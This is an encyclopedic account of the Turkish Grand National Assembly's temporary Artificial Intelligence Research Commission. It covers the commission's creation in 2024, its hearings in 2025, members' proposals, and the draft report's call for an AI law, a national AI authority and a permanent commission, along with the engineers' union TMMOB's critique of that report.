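# The Turkish Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Research Commission

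## How the commission was set up and how it worked

The Artificial Intelligence Research Commission was a temporary, all-party commission of Türkiye's single-chamber parliament, the Grand National Assembly (Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi, TBMM). The Assembly voted to create it on 2 October 2024 and asked it to work out what Türkiye could gain from AI, what law the technology needs, and how to prevent the risks of its use. Its 22 members worked from January to May 2025 under Fatih Dönmez of the governing Justice and Development Party (AK Party). Their report, 860 pages long in draft, calls for a Turkish AI law, a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission.

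### What a research commission can do

Article 98 of the Constitution defines parliamentary research as an examination to obtain information on a particular subject. Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, a party group or at least twenty deputies may request one, and the General Assembly (the full chamber) decides whether to open it. The opposition can therefore request research, but needs the majority's votes to open it. TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2024), the Assembly's official journal, records that on the day of the AI vote, the chamber rejected proposals from two opposition parties to take up an inquiry into the murder of an eight-year-old girl, Narin Güran.

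Under Rule 105, a research commission can demand information from ministries, local authorities, universities and other public bodies, inspect them on site and call in their officials. It may also consult outside experts. Its inquiries cannot cover state secrets or trade secrets. It has three months to finish its work, with one further month if needed.

The commission's report is not binding, because the procedure is for providing information rather than making decisions. Its recommendations for legislation take effect only if deputies introduce a bill and the General Assembly adopts it, and those addressed to a ministry only if the ministry acts. The General Assembly can debate the report, but the debate does not turn its recommendations into law. English translations sometimes misleadingly call the body an "investigation" commission. A parliamentary investigation (*soruşturma*) is a different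 and more serious procedure, for alleged offences by ministers and vice-presidents.

### Six motions from six parties

Each of the six party groups then in the Assembly supported one of the founding motions, either as a group or through its deputies.

| Motion | Who tabled it | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 10/235 | Ceylan Akça Cupolo and 20 deputies (DEM Party, pro-Kurdish left) | Identify the risks of AI, define people's digital rights and create the legal groundwork |
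| 10/837 | Yunus Emre and 20 deputies (Republican People's Party, CHP, the main opposition) | Follow technological change, AI above all, and develop proposals that help employment |
| 10/1601 | Fatih Dönmez and 96 deputies (AK Party) | Determine the steps and the law needed to secure AI's gains; identify its social risks and the measures against them |
| 10/1602 | Erkan Akçay and Filiz Kılıç for the group of the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), the AK Party's ally | The same, in almost the same words |
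| 10/1800 | İsa Mesih Şahin for the Saadet Party group (conservative opposition) | Set targets, create the legal groundwork and speed up AI projects |
| 10/1801 | Mehmet Satuk Buğra Kavuncu for the İYİ Party group (nationalist opposition) | Determine strategic steps for effective and safe use |

The journal gives a firm date only for the last of these motions, which reached the Assembly's presidency on 2 October 2024, the day of the debate. Dönmez told the chamber that the AK Party had tabled its own motion in the previous legislative year and that a crowded agenda had delayed it. The DEM and CHP motions have much lower numbers, so they were probably older still. The opposition had therefore probably asked for an inquiry first, and it went ahead once the governing party wanted it too. The AK Party group then proposed that the chamber debate all six motions together.

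The DEM Party's motion began with concerns about risks and rights, the CHP's with concerns about jobs, and Saadet's with concerns about the speed of Turkish projects. The wording the Assembly adopted is closest to that of the AK Party and the MHP.

In the debate, Mustafa Kaya of Saadet said that Türkiye spent 105 dollars per head on research and development in 2017, compared with 1,260 in both Japan and South Korea, and that it produced only 5% of the chips it needed. His colleague Sema Silkin Ün wanted the law to specify who is responsible when an AI system makes a wrong decision, and wanted algorithms to be open to audit. Hasan Öztürk of the CHP wanted the security of personal data near the top of the commission's agenda, citing leaks from the state's online services. Ednan Arslan, also of the CHP, urged Türkiye to join the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy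 and the rule of law.

Dönmez opened by reading aloud a speech that an AI program had written after he gave it the occasion and a word count. He then added his own remarks. The speech included a fairly sensible list of duties for the future commission: examine existing AI policy, study what had worked abroad, identify the investments Türkiye needed and say what ethical and legal rules it required. Dönmez thought the program had chosen the right content, though he acknowledged that he had perhaps steered it a little.

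In four votes, the chamber then approved opening the inquiry, setting the membership at 22, limiting the term to three months and allowing the commission to work outside Ankara. TBMM's journal does not give the vote counts. The law firm Moroğlu Arseven identifies the resulting text as Decision 1426, which the Official Gazette published in issue 32683 on 5 October 2024. The decision cites Article 98 of the Constitution and Rules 104 and 105.

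The decision's long title sets out the commission's mandate, which was to determine the steps to take on the gains of AI, establish the legal groundwork in this field, and identify measures against the risks of using it. According to TBMM's minutes of a visit to TÜBİTAK, the state research council, on 3 February 2025, Dönmez said the commission would do the legal work if there turned out to be a need for legislation. The decision was worded as if that need were already established.

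### Members and officers

The three months were to run from the election of the commission's officers, not from the vote in the chamber. The commission did not elect them until 14 January 2025, more than three months after its creation. It chose Dönmez as chair, Jülide Sarıeroğlu as vice-chair, Büşra Paker as spokesperson and Levent Uysal as clerk. The first three belong to the AK Party and Uysal to the MHP, so the governing alliance held all four posts.

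Dönmez, an electrical engineer, was minister of energy and natural resources from 2018 to 2023. Before that he was the ministry's undersecretary, its most senior civil servant.

Seats on the Assembly's commissions normally follow the size of the party groups. In the founding debate, Arslan had asked for equal representation instead, arguing that it would give better results. The commission's minutes identify members by province, not party, so they don't show the party breakdown of the 22 seats. Members from both sides of the chamber spoke, including Mehmet Ali Çelebi and Lütfiye Selva Çam from the AK Party and Öztürk and Utku Çakırözer from the CHP. Sevilay Çelenk of the DEM Party and Ün, who had spoken for Saadet in October, also took part.

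### The strategy already in force

When the commission met on 28 January 2025 to plan its work, Çelebi advised his colleagues to build on what the state had already done rather than repeat it. He meant the National AI Strategy 2021–2025, Turkey's first strategy document on AI. His summary, in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), is a useful guide to who was in charge of what at the time.

A steering board under the vice-president of the Republic directed the strategy. The Digital Transformation Office of the Presidency and the Ministry of Industry and Technology shared its secretariat. The Digital Transformation Office was responsible for building an AI ecosystem for the public sector. The ministry and TÜBİTAK's AI Institute were responsible for setting up laboratories where the state and companies would develop applications together. Working groups under the steering board covered technical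 infrastructure, human resources, data governance, law and ethics, and trustworthy AI. Several ministries, including Justice, Health and Defence, had their own AI units.

The strategy had six priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures. Çelebi recalled its main targets as 1,000 AI jobs in the public sector by the end of 2025, 50,000 AI jobs in all, and a 5% contribution to gross domestic product. In January 2025, with eleven months of the strategy left to run, he wanted the commission to find out how much of this the government had achieved. Çam also asked for an analysis of the current situation against the strategy.

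Parliament asked the commission to prepare for AI legislation while a government group was already doing much the same work. Servet Gül, the Justice Ministry's head of information technology, told the commission on 8 April that his directorate coordinated the strategy's working group on law and ethics. TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025) records that the group's tasks included drafting ethical principles and proposing legislation suited to Türkiye's social and legal structure. Four years into the strategy, the group was still working on them.

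By May the Digital Transformation Office's position also looked uncertain. Çakırözer, who admitted that he did not know the internal discussions well, had the impression that the office no longer knew its role after the state created a new cybersecurity body. He thought the office might be unable to take on AI, and that a new structure or a stronger existing one would have to do it.

### Four months of work

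At the planning meeting, Dönmez said the commission had "three plus one" months, of which two weeks had already passed, so he evidently expected an extension from the start. He had also obtained permission for the commission to meet while the General Assembly was in session, with its members counted as present in the chamber. Öztürk, a computer engineer by training, already doubted that the time would be enough for such a broad subject.

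There was a small dispute at the same meeting over who would advise the commission. Uysal had assembled a team at İstanbul Nişantaşı University that was ready to work with the members around the clock, and he offered a list of experts. Çakırözer replied that the commission should not give such work to one department of one university when Türkiye had more than two hundred universities, and suggested a mixed group if it wanted academic help. Çelebi preferred to call one person for each of the strategy's working groups to save time. The commission eventually organised most of its hearings by theme.

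On 8 April, six days before the term ran out, Dönmez put a one-month extension to the vote. The members agreed unanimously, and the request went to the Assembly's presidency for submission to the General Assembly. The new term began on 14 April. The commission held its last meeting on 13 May, the day before its mandate expired. By then its work had included twelve earlier meetings, three study visits and a national summit the week before.

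The commission held that last meeting to collect its members' views on the report, but they had no draft to read because academics and other experts appointed by the commission were still writing it. One of these experts was Osman Gazi Güçlütürk, a law lecturer at Galatasaray University who had also given evidence. Dönmez showed a single slide listing the planned chapters. The first would give an overview of AI technologies, the second would cover their benefits, the third their risks, and the fourth the legal framework and existing legislation. A conclusion would contain the recommendations. The order follows the mandate closely, and Dönmez said that members could still add or remove headings.

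Çelenk suggested that members should see the draft and have a few days to respond. She had just come from an international parliamentary meeting in South Africa where everyone had received the draft text days ahead. Çakırözer then asked Dönmez whether members would see a draft and whether they would meet again once they had. According to TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), Dönmez said they would see a draft. He said the commission could hold no official meeting after its term but could still take members' views, perhaps informally, perhaps in twos and threes or by party group. He had not decided. Çakırözer said it would have been more productive to hold this last meeting on the basis of a draft.

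Both members made the complaint politely and thanked Dönmez warmly for the way he had chaired. The complaint still has some merit, because although members could send in written opinions after 13 May, they could no longer debate an actual text in a formal, minuted session. Any bargaining over the wording would have to happen off the record. Çakırözer also complained about the hearings. He had asked to see the programme two or three meetings ahead so that members could propose speakers, but this had mostly not happened. Dönmez saw few serious differences between the parties and hoped for a report based on the widest possible common ground.

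### The report after the commission

Writing the report took far longer than the inquiry. Press reports suggest the draft was finished in early 2026, at least seven months after the commission's mandate expired. The Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects, TMMOB (2026), had the text by 1 April 2026, when it published an eight-page critique that quotes the executive summary page by page and discusses many of the recommendations by number. The union also complains that the recommendations repeat one another, as though the writers had been trying to reach one hundred.

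The *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the government's AI action plan for 2026–2030, lists the commission's report as one of four texts used in preparing the plan. The other three are the National AI Strategy 2021–2025, the action plan for 2024–2025 and a policy document from the Presidency's council for science and technology.

It is unclear when the report was tabled, what its printed number (*sıra sayısı*) is, whether it drew any dissenting opinions, or whether the General Assembly debated it. Reports that come before the General Assembly carry such a number, like the 143 on the teachers' bill that was next on the agenda after the AI debate in October 2024. TMMOB's critique mentions none of these details, but it deals with the report's content and not its passage through parliament, so the omissions prove little. The full text of the report was not available for this account, and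 the details of its wording given above come from TMMOB's quotations.

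## Whom the commission heard and what they said

The commission heard witnesses at eleven of its thirteen meetings, and gathered more evidence on its three visits and at the summit in May 2025. The table follows the chronology that Dönmez read out on the last day, as recorded in the minutes of the thirteenth meeting, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi, 13'üncü Toplantı* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Theme | Witnesses or hosts |
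|---|---|---|
| 3 February (visit) | Research, computing power, skills | TÜBİTAK |
| 4 February | National strategy, uses of AI, international work | Digital Transformation Office |
| 11 February | Deepfakes, data security | Information and Communication Technologies Authority (the telecoms regulator), Personal Data Protection Authority |
| 17 February (visit) | University research and teaching | Istanbul Technical University, Koç University |
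| 18 February | The AI sector as a whole | AI Policies Association, TÜBİSAD (the IT industry's association), Open Data Association |
| 25 February | Health | Ministry of Health, Şeref Sağıroğlu, the company HEAVY.AI |
| 11 March | Ethics | Merve Hickok, Melike Tanberk, Ahmet Ulvi Türkbağ |
| 18 March | Economy and digital finance | Ministry of Treasury and Finance, Ufuk Akçiğit, İlker Kuruöz, Mehmet Sinan Toktay |
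| 25 March | Education | Ministry of National Education, the company SEBİT, Veysel Bozkurt, Aras Bozkurt, the school pupil Oğuz Kağan Olgun |
| 8 April | Law | Ministry of Justice, Osman Gazi Güçlütürk, the company NewMind |
| 15 April | Private sector | Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC |
| 22 April | Agriculture and employment | Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, State Hydraulic Works, General Directorate of Forestry, the statistics office TurkStat, the employment agency İŞKUR, Asım Egemen Yılmaz |
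| 28 April (visit) | Cars, defence, quantum computing | TOBB University of Economics and Technology, the carmaker Togg, the defence company Baykar |
| 30 April | Media, art and culture | Directorate of Communications, Anadolu Agency, Alp Doğu Eser, a private company |
| Week of 5 May (summit) | Five panels | Party representatives and outside speakers |

State bodies spoke at eight of the eleven hearings. Companies had less time, and the four big audit and advisory firms shared one meeting, where they described AI ventures abroad and how Türkiye might apply the same ideas. The commission also planned to visit Sabancı University, but an earthquake prevented it.

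### Research, strategy and a bill in preparation

The commission first heard outside evidence from TÜBİTAK, whose data centre houses ARF ACC, the country's most powerful supercomputer. According to TBMM's *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025), Mehmet Haklıdır, director of TÜBİTAK's AI Institute, explained to members the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, general AI, which would think as a person does, and a superintelligence beyond both. He estimated that 95 or 96% of the AI in use was narrow. He cited a forecast of 2040 for general AI and suspected that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic named earlier dates to keep investors interested. After two more years of progress, 2040 looks like a very cautious guess.

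Haklıdır also proposed an industrial policy in which Türkiye would first meet its own needs, then reduce its dependence on imported products, and then export AI in fields where it already has expertise and trading partners.

Hasan Mandal, rector of Istanbul Technical University, pressed for an AI model trained to understand and write Turkish. He thought it very risky for the country to remain only a user of other people's AI, and complained that few people in Türkiye discussed the matter. TBMM's *İstanbul Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025) also records him saying that 99 of the 1,172 scientists in Türkiye on a list of the world's most influential 2% worked on AI and image processing. He said the difficulty was keeping them.

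Not all members accepted the case for a Turkish model. Çakırözer saw advantages in one but wondered whether it would confine the country, given how much more material exists in English. Çam supported it because she wanted AI systems to give correct information about Türkiye.

At the hearing with the Digital Transformation Office on 4 February, Dönmez first asked whether the government needed a statute on AI, and how urgently. Yusuf Tancan, the office's acting head, answered that his staff and the Ministry of Industry and Technology were already working on alignment with the EU's AI Act, which sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk. Some officials wanted to begin with executive regulations, which are quicker to issue. The office could accept that if a statute followed without delay.

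İlayda Süer, a lawyer at the office, told Çakırözer that a bill would come to parliament only after two ministries had studied how the EU rules would affect the Turkish economy, which she expected to take some time. She told Ün that a general AI law would not remove the need for separate rules on personal data, intellectual property and defective products. Both statements are in the minutes of the second meeting, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi, 2'nci Toplantı* (2025). The commission therefore knew from its first hearing that the executive was preparing its own bill.

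Yunus Emre of the CHP wanted democracy and human rights on the agenda and asked about the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Tancan said that 37 countries had signed it, that Türkiye intended to, and that parliament would then have to approve it. His colleague Şeyma Özcan, who had helped negotiate the text, said negotiators had argued for a year over whether it should apply to companies as well as governments. Türkiye and the EU wanted it to cover both, while the United States, Canada, Britain, Israel and Japan wanted to treat companies separately. The negotiators left the choice to each state.

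Two AK Party members, Selman Özboyacı and Sarıeroğlu, asked the office about the results of the National AI Strategy. Tancan had said the government completed 60% of its first action plan, and they wanted to know what had happened to the other 40%. Furkan Civelek, who coordinated digital transformation at the office, replied that officials had dropped some actions from the plan, which predated ChatGPT, because newer technology had made them obsolete, and had revised others for a new plan with 71 actions. He thought the public sector was not in great shape and badly needed skilled people. He also thought Türkiye might miss its 2025 target for AI's share of GDP but reach it soon afterwards.

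The office's most concrete results were in health. The Health Ministry had been using the office's system for reading mammograms in cancer screening since February 2024. In tests on data from more than 700,000 people, the system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, meaning it missed about one cancer in eight and wrongly flagged about one healthy person in ten. Because of these errors, it matters that the office offers the system as an aid to radiologists.

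Arslan, also of the CHP, then asked who would give him such health data, and under what rules, if he had a child with type 1 diabetes and founded a company to build an artificial pancreas. Civelek replied that there was no very clear rule yet. The office was drafting a national data strategy that would broadly follow the EU and look for more flexibility where EU law allowed it.

The office's previous head, Ali Taha Koç, had become chief executive of the telecoms company Turkcell, and Çakırözer asked whether ethics rules governed such moves. Tancan said the office had no such restriction and that both sides gained from the exchange of staff. Dönmez saw no conflict of interest because the office does not regulate telecoms. Çakırözer was not convinced, and thought Tancan was making the office sound more modest than its work suggested.

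He and Ayyüce Türkeş Taş of the İYİ Party also thought that the state was too dominant in Turkish AI. Civelek attributed this impression to his slides, which concentrated on public projects, and pointed to more than a thousand AI start-ups. Türkeş Taş said that she had Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in nearly every room at home and could speak to it only in English. She would believe in the private sector's contribution when she could use a Turkish product herself.

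### Fifty thousand jobs and one supercomputer

At the same hearing, Çakırözer asked how close the country was to the strategy's target of 50,000 AI jobs. Civelek could not give a reliable figure. He explained that the state needed official definitions of AI occupations before it could count the jobs. The action plan provided for these definitions, but they did not exist yet. Companies had made their own counts, but the totals varied widely because their definitions differed. He hoped that social-security records would provide an exact number once the official definitions were ready, perhaps in a year or two.

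On 13 May, Çakırözer recalled the target as 50,000 experts and said an official had told him that the number was impossible to establish. In that case, he said, the government should not set such showy targets. According to TBMM, the target was for jobs, not experts, and Civelek's answer was closer to "not yet". His complaint is still fair, because the strategy was in its last year and the government could not tell whether it had met one of its main targets.

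Çakırözer also made the other complaint about capacity. The supercomputer had impressed him, but he had gathered from companies, and even more from academics, that they could use it only by appointment. His account is second-hand and gives no waiting times or numbers of users. Users of research supercomputers commonly book time or queue for it, so the need for an appointment does not by itself prove a shortage.

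Civelek told the members that smaller firms struggled to afford access to GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. TÜBİTAK was setting up a GPU cluster and paying for Turkish users' time on the European supercomputer MareNostrum. Şeyma Özcan said that even a buyer with plenty of money could not get chips from Nvidia, the main supplier, whether from current production or the following year's.

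Data centres were another obstacle. Civelek said a server cabinet in Türkiye typically drew 5 or 6 kilowatts, while one for AI needed 30 or even 100. He thought the investment required, billions of dollars, was too much for Türkiye alone and recommended joint projects with the Turkic states and Arab countries.

### Ethics, law, farming and jobs

Hickok joined the ethics hearing on 11 March from Tokyo and Tanberk from Britain, while Türkbağ attended in person. Dönmez summed up their subject as ethics, social responsibility and the principles for auditing AI. Of the commission's meetings, this hearing came closest to the session Emre had asked for in February. Dönmez had told him then that democracy, human rights and data protection would be on the agenda, but no meeting had democracy or human rights as its stated theme.

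Çakırözer later argued against treating ethics as a separate subject. He wanted someone trained in ethics to work beside the scientists and lawyers in every field, especially health, and he wanted lawmakers to consider ethics while writing the rules, not afterwards.

The law hearing on 8 April was also held at a member's request. Zülküf Uçar of the DEM Party had asked for a meeting on legal questions on 4 February, and Dönmez had agreed. At the hearing, representatives of the Ministry of Justice, Güçlütürk and a team from NewMind led by the lawyer Ali Göksu discussed the use of AI in court proceedings and its effects on the legal professions.

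The commission never received an answer to the question of who would bear the penalty when a self-driving car hits someone. Arslan called out the question in February, when Tancan showed a video of a self-driving Uber car hitting a cyclist. Tancan replied that it was one of the questions still open. In May Öztürk said the summit had not answered it either. Uçar said the answer could be the manufacturer, the system's designers, the car's owner, the driver, the insurer or the AI itself. He thought the traditional tests of intent and fault could no longer settle such a case on their own.

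On 22 April the commission covered agriculture and employment together. The Agriculture Ministry and the water and forestry agencies spoke about using AI in farming and in fighting forest fires. The discussion also covered data. The Digital Transformation Office was already testing a platform that would let researchers combine records from the ministry, the water agency and the weather service to analyze farm production in more detail.

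TurkStat, the head of İŞKUR and the academic Asım Egemen Yılmaz also gave evidence that day. The commission had already heard different views about jobs during its visits. Haklıdır thought that AI would strengthen workers and that people had feared every earlier industrial revolution in the same way. Burak Berk Üstündağ of Istanbul Technical University said that AI was already taking over entry-level work in technology companies, which is a worrying prospect for young graduates whatever happens to total employment. He estimated that AI could reduce a workforce by 20 to 50%, but he thought the main gain would come from skilled staff who used it to produce up to ten times as much value.

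The summit, called From Data to Decision, filled a hall of about 370 seats. Commission members chaired its five panels, and the parties presented their views in the first. Only the DEM Party was absent, because Çelenk was still returning from a long trip. Çam recalled that few people in the audience said they feared for their jobs. She also noted that audience members had said they used AI, so their answers are weak evidence about the wider workforce.

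### The people the commission did not hear

Dönmez's chronology lists no trade union, professional chamber or bar association. Çakırözer said that professional chambers had been telling commission members individually about their fears for employment and could have told the whole commission. He also regretted that the Union of Turkish Bar Associations had not presented its work on AI at the law hearing. He acknowledged that the commission had invited some of the people his side had proposed and suggested that it take written submissions from the rest.

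Dönmez replied that time had run out for some witnesses and that others would have repeated what members had already heard. He had asked for written opinions from the bar union and the Chamber of Computer Engineers, among others, and planned to approach trade unions and TMMOB. Every public body would also receive a questionnaire about the risks it saw, its capacity and whether it needed new legislation. Written opinions partly make up for the missing testimony, but members cannot question the people who wrote them.

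Çelenk said she would have liked to hear Füsun Sarp Nebil, whom she described as one of the most important names in the field in Türkiye, and Yaman Akdeniz of the Freedom of Expression Association, who could have spoken about AI and free speech. She explained their absence partly self-critically, saying that the DEM Party had stopped making suggestions because other commissions so often turned them down. She did not say that this commission had refused either name.

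Sarıeroğlu thought the commission had kept a fair balance between universities, companies and public bodies in the time it had, and that the summit had added views missing from the hearings.

### What members asked for on 13 May

A permanent parliamentary commission had the broadest support. Öztürk and Çakırözer of the CHP, Ün, Uysal of the MHP, and four AK Party members (Çam, Paker, Şahin Tin and Cahit Özkan) asked for one. The Assembly already had a commission on digital media, but Öztürk, who sat on it, said it dealt mainly with the press, copyright and communication. Tin hoped a permanent body would keep the report from being forgotten. Numan Kurtulmuş, the Assembly's speaker, had endorsed the idea at the summit, and Paker took his words as close to a promise.

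Members from both sides of the chamber also wanted one body to coordinate AI policy, because ministries were working separately and sometimes wasting money, but they differed over its form. Ün and Öztürk imagined a high-level board that might later become a ministry, while Çakırözer would accept a new or existing institution as long as it was not a cumbersome bureaucracy. Ayşe Böhürler of the AK Party wanted something faster than a ministry, perhaps attached to the Presidency. Özkan proposed a presidency for data and AI modelled on the state's defence industry agency, which he credited with Türkiye's success in drones. Sarıeroğlu asked the report's writers to compare foreign models first.

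Opposition members were cautious about strict regulation. Çakırözer said that he had at first favoured more regulation, but academics had persuaded him of the need to move quickly, and he now wanted a flexible law. Uçar warned that intrusive legislation could slow innovation, and wanted the law to focus for now on discrimination in data and algorithms.

Özkan went much further, calling the European approach obstructive and preferring the American emphasis on investment and enterprise. He argued that Turkish users already gave their data to American platforms every day, so strict limits at home would mostly hold back Turkish companies. Paker also opposed a law based only on AI's dangers. Their colleague Tin, however, thought legislation was necessary and doubted that AI systems would adequately protect the personal data people gave them.

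Çelenk proposed the most detailed list of safeguards. She asked for a legal duty of algorithmic transparency, priority for human oversight of automated decisions, constitutional protection of personal data, ethics boards, and AI literacy lessons from the first years of school. She cited COMPAS, a system that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and said it had rated Black defendants as riskier than the facts justified. Recent legislation on social media and disinformation also made her uneasy about how the state might use a new law, and she wanted free expression protected.

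Uçar also proposed social impact assessments before any public or private system goes into use, a way to have wrong decisions annulled, and compensation for people harmed by them. Aykut Kaya, a deputy for Antalya, wanted a clear legal definition of high-risk AI, with approval procedures in health, finance and critical infrastructure.

AK Party members made their own proposals on ethics. Böhürler wanted a quota for women in the teams that build AI, or at least support for their inclusion, after hearing that AI systems were biased against women, older people and disabled people. She also asked for new categories of crime and for a scientific ethics commission on the combination of AI and genetics. Sarıeroğlu wanted ethics at the centre of the report. Çelebi suggested giving 70% of the report to AI's benefits and 30% to ethical and philosophical concerns. Öztürk and Uysal both asked for labels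 on AI-generated content.

Much of the remaining discussion concerned resources. Çakırözer asked for more money for GPUs and reminded his colleagues that the GPUs would also need electricity. Ün wanted a domestic cloud service, and Paker data centres that young companies could use. Paker and Çakırözer both urged the state to share more of its data in anonymised form, while Çelebi proposed turning TurkStat into a data agency. Öztürk suggested a technology investment bank, and Tin wanted existing support schemes to bring AI to medium-sized firms and farmers.

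Kaya cited OECD data, based on LinkedIn profiles, showing that Türkiye had the fourth-largest net loss of AI talent among 48 countries and that the outflow had grown for five years. Çakırözer wanted the state to respond by funding doctoral programmes better, providing better jobs for their graduates, and thinking carefully before opening AI degrees at every university. Paker said she found the employment question hard to grasp, and asked for a planned and perhaps slower transition in the occupations that stood to lose work.

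## What the report proposes on risks, law and oversight

The draft report calls for a Turkish AI law, a Türkiye AI Authority, a National AI Security Strategy and a permanent parliamentary commission. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally* outlines the draft as a whole. TMMOB's critique is more detailed but less complete. It quotes seven passages of the executive summary and comments on 32 of the roughly one hundred recommendations, and some of the comments give only an indirect idea of what the commission had proposed.

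### The risks in the report

The executive summary warns that people can hardly tell deepfakes, AI-made imitations of someone's face or voice, from the real thing. It says deepfakes could damage public health and trust, interfere with elections or stir up unrest. TMMOB does not dispute this, but asks who will protect citizens from the state. It accuses the country's leaders of using AI unethically, and public bodies of letting personal data be stolen or sold, but gives no examples. It also asks how well Türkiye's forensic laboratories can examine deepfakes, which matters because a law against fake videos is of little use if a court cannot establish that a video is fake.

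The summary also warns that unfair algorithmic decisions could cause a crisis of justice throughout society, yet the draft recommends wider use of AI in the justice system. TMMOB replies that the government and the courts already cause such a crisis without AI, and says the draft presents automated decisions in public services as progress. TMMOB fears that officials will lose discretion and citizens will find it harder to appeal, and it wants a human to make the final decision in every case. Çelenk and Uçar had asked for similar safeguards in May 2025.

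Another risk is dependence on foreign suppliers. The summary describes a loss of digital sovereignty, because a few global companies control the chips and software that AI runs on. TMMOB thinks this understates the problem, since large companies also control the models, applications and AI agents. This is a fair criticism, because a country that made its own chips could still depend on foreign models.

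Hürriyet Daily News also reports risks by sector. In health, weak data protection and poor cybersecurity could undermine public trust. In education, students' data is at risk, and schools use incompatible digital systems. In defence, terrorist organisations could use AI to offset the advantages of a stronger army.

Neither account mentions a passage on AI systems escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The 860-page draft may well contain one, but it does not seem to have shaped the main recommendations. TMMOB does not include this among the many omissions it complains about. On its first visit, the commission had heard about superintelligence from a speaker who did not expect even general AI until around 2040, so members had little reason to treat the matter as urgent.

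The Turkish word *güvenlik* adds to the uncertainty because it means both safety and security. The proposed *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Güvenlik Stratejisi* could be a plan to stop AI systems from doing accidental harm, to defend the country against attackers, or both. In *Türkiye's digital independence*, a column for the newspaper Yeni Şafak, Özdemir (2026) translates it as a "security" strategy. TMMOB seems to have understood it that way too. Commenting on recommendation 7, which probably contains the strategy, it says the state is already working on an AI strategy and a cybersecurity plan and may not need another document.

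### A law written for Türkiye

Recommendation 27 proposes a Turkish AI law. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the draft calls for rules that fit Türkiye's social, economic and security needs rather than rules copied from abroad. The draft also lists regulatory barriers among the country's weaknesses, so the law would have to restrain AI companies without slowing them down. Commission members had already disagreed about how to do that.

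The clearest rule in the press account is a ban on AI systems that manipulate people's will or push them into doing things they would not otherwise do. TMMOB's comments give an idea of several others:

- a trustworthy-AI mark with certification (recommendation 27)
- rules on malicious use (32 and 33)
- protection of intellectual property (37)
- checks on AI applications that the public uses directly, apparently with monitoring after release (38)
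- a label on AI-generated content (55)

TMMOB welcomes the checks and the label, and agrees that creative design work needs protection specific to AI. It is less convinced by the rules on malicious use and asks what they would add to a general law on the misuse of information technology. They might make developers liable for systems that made an offence easy, whereas ordinary criminal law deals mainly with the person who commits it. TMMOB's comments do not show whether the commission had this in mind.

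The union also objects to recommendation 4, which refers to "national values". It considers the term biased from the start and would instead base the rules on universal rights that protect nature and living things.

### How the proposal compares with the EU's AI Act

TMMOB expects the EU's AI Act to be the decisive influence on Turkish legislation, whatever the draft says about copying. The proposed Turkish ban on manipulation suggests that TMMOB is right, because its wording is so similar to the Act's that the commission probably drew on it. The Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made. However, the EU ban applies only where the manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to. Hürriyet Daily News mentions no such condition in the Turkish proposal, and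 without one the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising.

The trust mark's European counterpart is the CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in courts, and will require systems for those uses to pass an assessment and carry the CE mark. The published accounts of the Turkish proposal include no comparable list, although the deputy Aykut Kaya had asked for a legal definition of high-risk AI. They also leave open whether the Turkish mark would be compulsory. The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 had already promised a trust mark, and TMMOB asks what happened to it.

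The largest difference concerns imports. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, and requires importers to check the systems first. TMMOB found no view on this in the report. TMMOB wants Türkiye to design a similar procedure for products from the United States, China and elsewhere. It also wants a study of the technical barriers Turkish manufacturers, such as carmakers, could face when selling to the EU.

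This is probably TMMOB's best objection. Commission members had themselves complained that Turkish users depend on American platforms, and a law that covered only domestic developers would burden Turkish companies while leaving out the systems people use most. The commission could still meet the objection in the drafting, for example by applying a ban on manipulative systems to every system on the Turkish market, wherever its developer is based.

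### The authority, the strategy and the permanent commission

The Türkiye AI Authority is meant to be a coordinating body. Haberler's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026) describes it as the body that would direct the country's response to AI's risks, and Özdemir hopes it would prevent an unaccountable technological power. Neither says it could license AI systems, inspect companies or impose fines. TMMOB, which had the report's text, says the report does not specify the authority's powers or what it could do if another institution ignored it. The union also could not tell which ministries would be responsible under the planned law or how institutions would share data.

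Even the authority's legal form is uncertain. TMMOB gives its name as *Türk Yapay Zekâ Kurumu (Başkanlığı)*, which combines the usual word for an agency with the word for a presidency, a body led by a single president. Members had disagreed about the form in May 2025, and the proposal may be vague because they never settled the matter.

The National AI Security Strategy would be a policy document that could set priorities for ministries but would not by itself give anyone power over a private company. Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026) describes the strategy's purpose as managing AI's risks, without further detail.

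The permanent parliamentary commission would cover advanced technologies and innovation in general. Permanent commissions of the Assembly normally examine bills before the full chamber votes on them, which a research commission cannot do. Hürriyet Daily News does not say whether the new commission would have this role, but without it the commission could do little more than hold discussions. This proposal depends less on the government than any of the others, because the Assembly could create the commission by statute, as it did with its digital media commission in 2020.

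### TMMOB's objections to the institutions

TMMOB thinks the report proposes so many bodies that it comes close to institutional chaos. Besides the authority, the proposed bodies include a Digital Talent Office and an AI-supported National Crisis and Disaster Management Centre. Özdemir also mentions an AI Ethics Council. TMMOB prefers a single institution with specialised units. It would make the talent office part of the authority and the crisis centre part of AFAD, the existing disaster agency.

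The union acknowledges that the report proposes the authority partly to prevent so many bodies from emerging. But an authority without defined powers could hardly control the other bodies, so the two objections reinforce each other.

TMMOB has its own interest in AI oversight because it wants the AI law to recognise it as a body that sets standards for AI products, checks them and approves them. It also asks to have authority over the datasets used to build AI systems, take a direct part in drafting the legislation, and act as independent auditor of AI in public institutions. It considers the relevant chamber's approval indispensable in each professional field.

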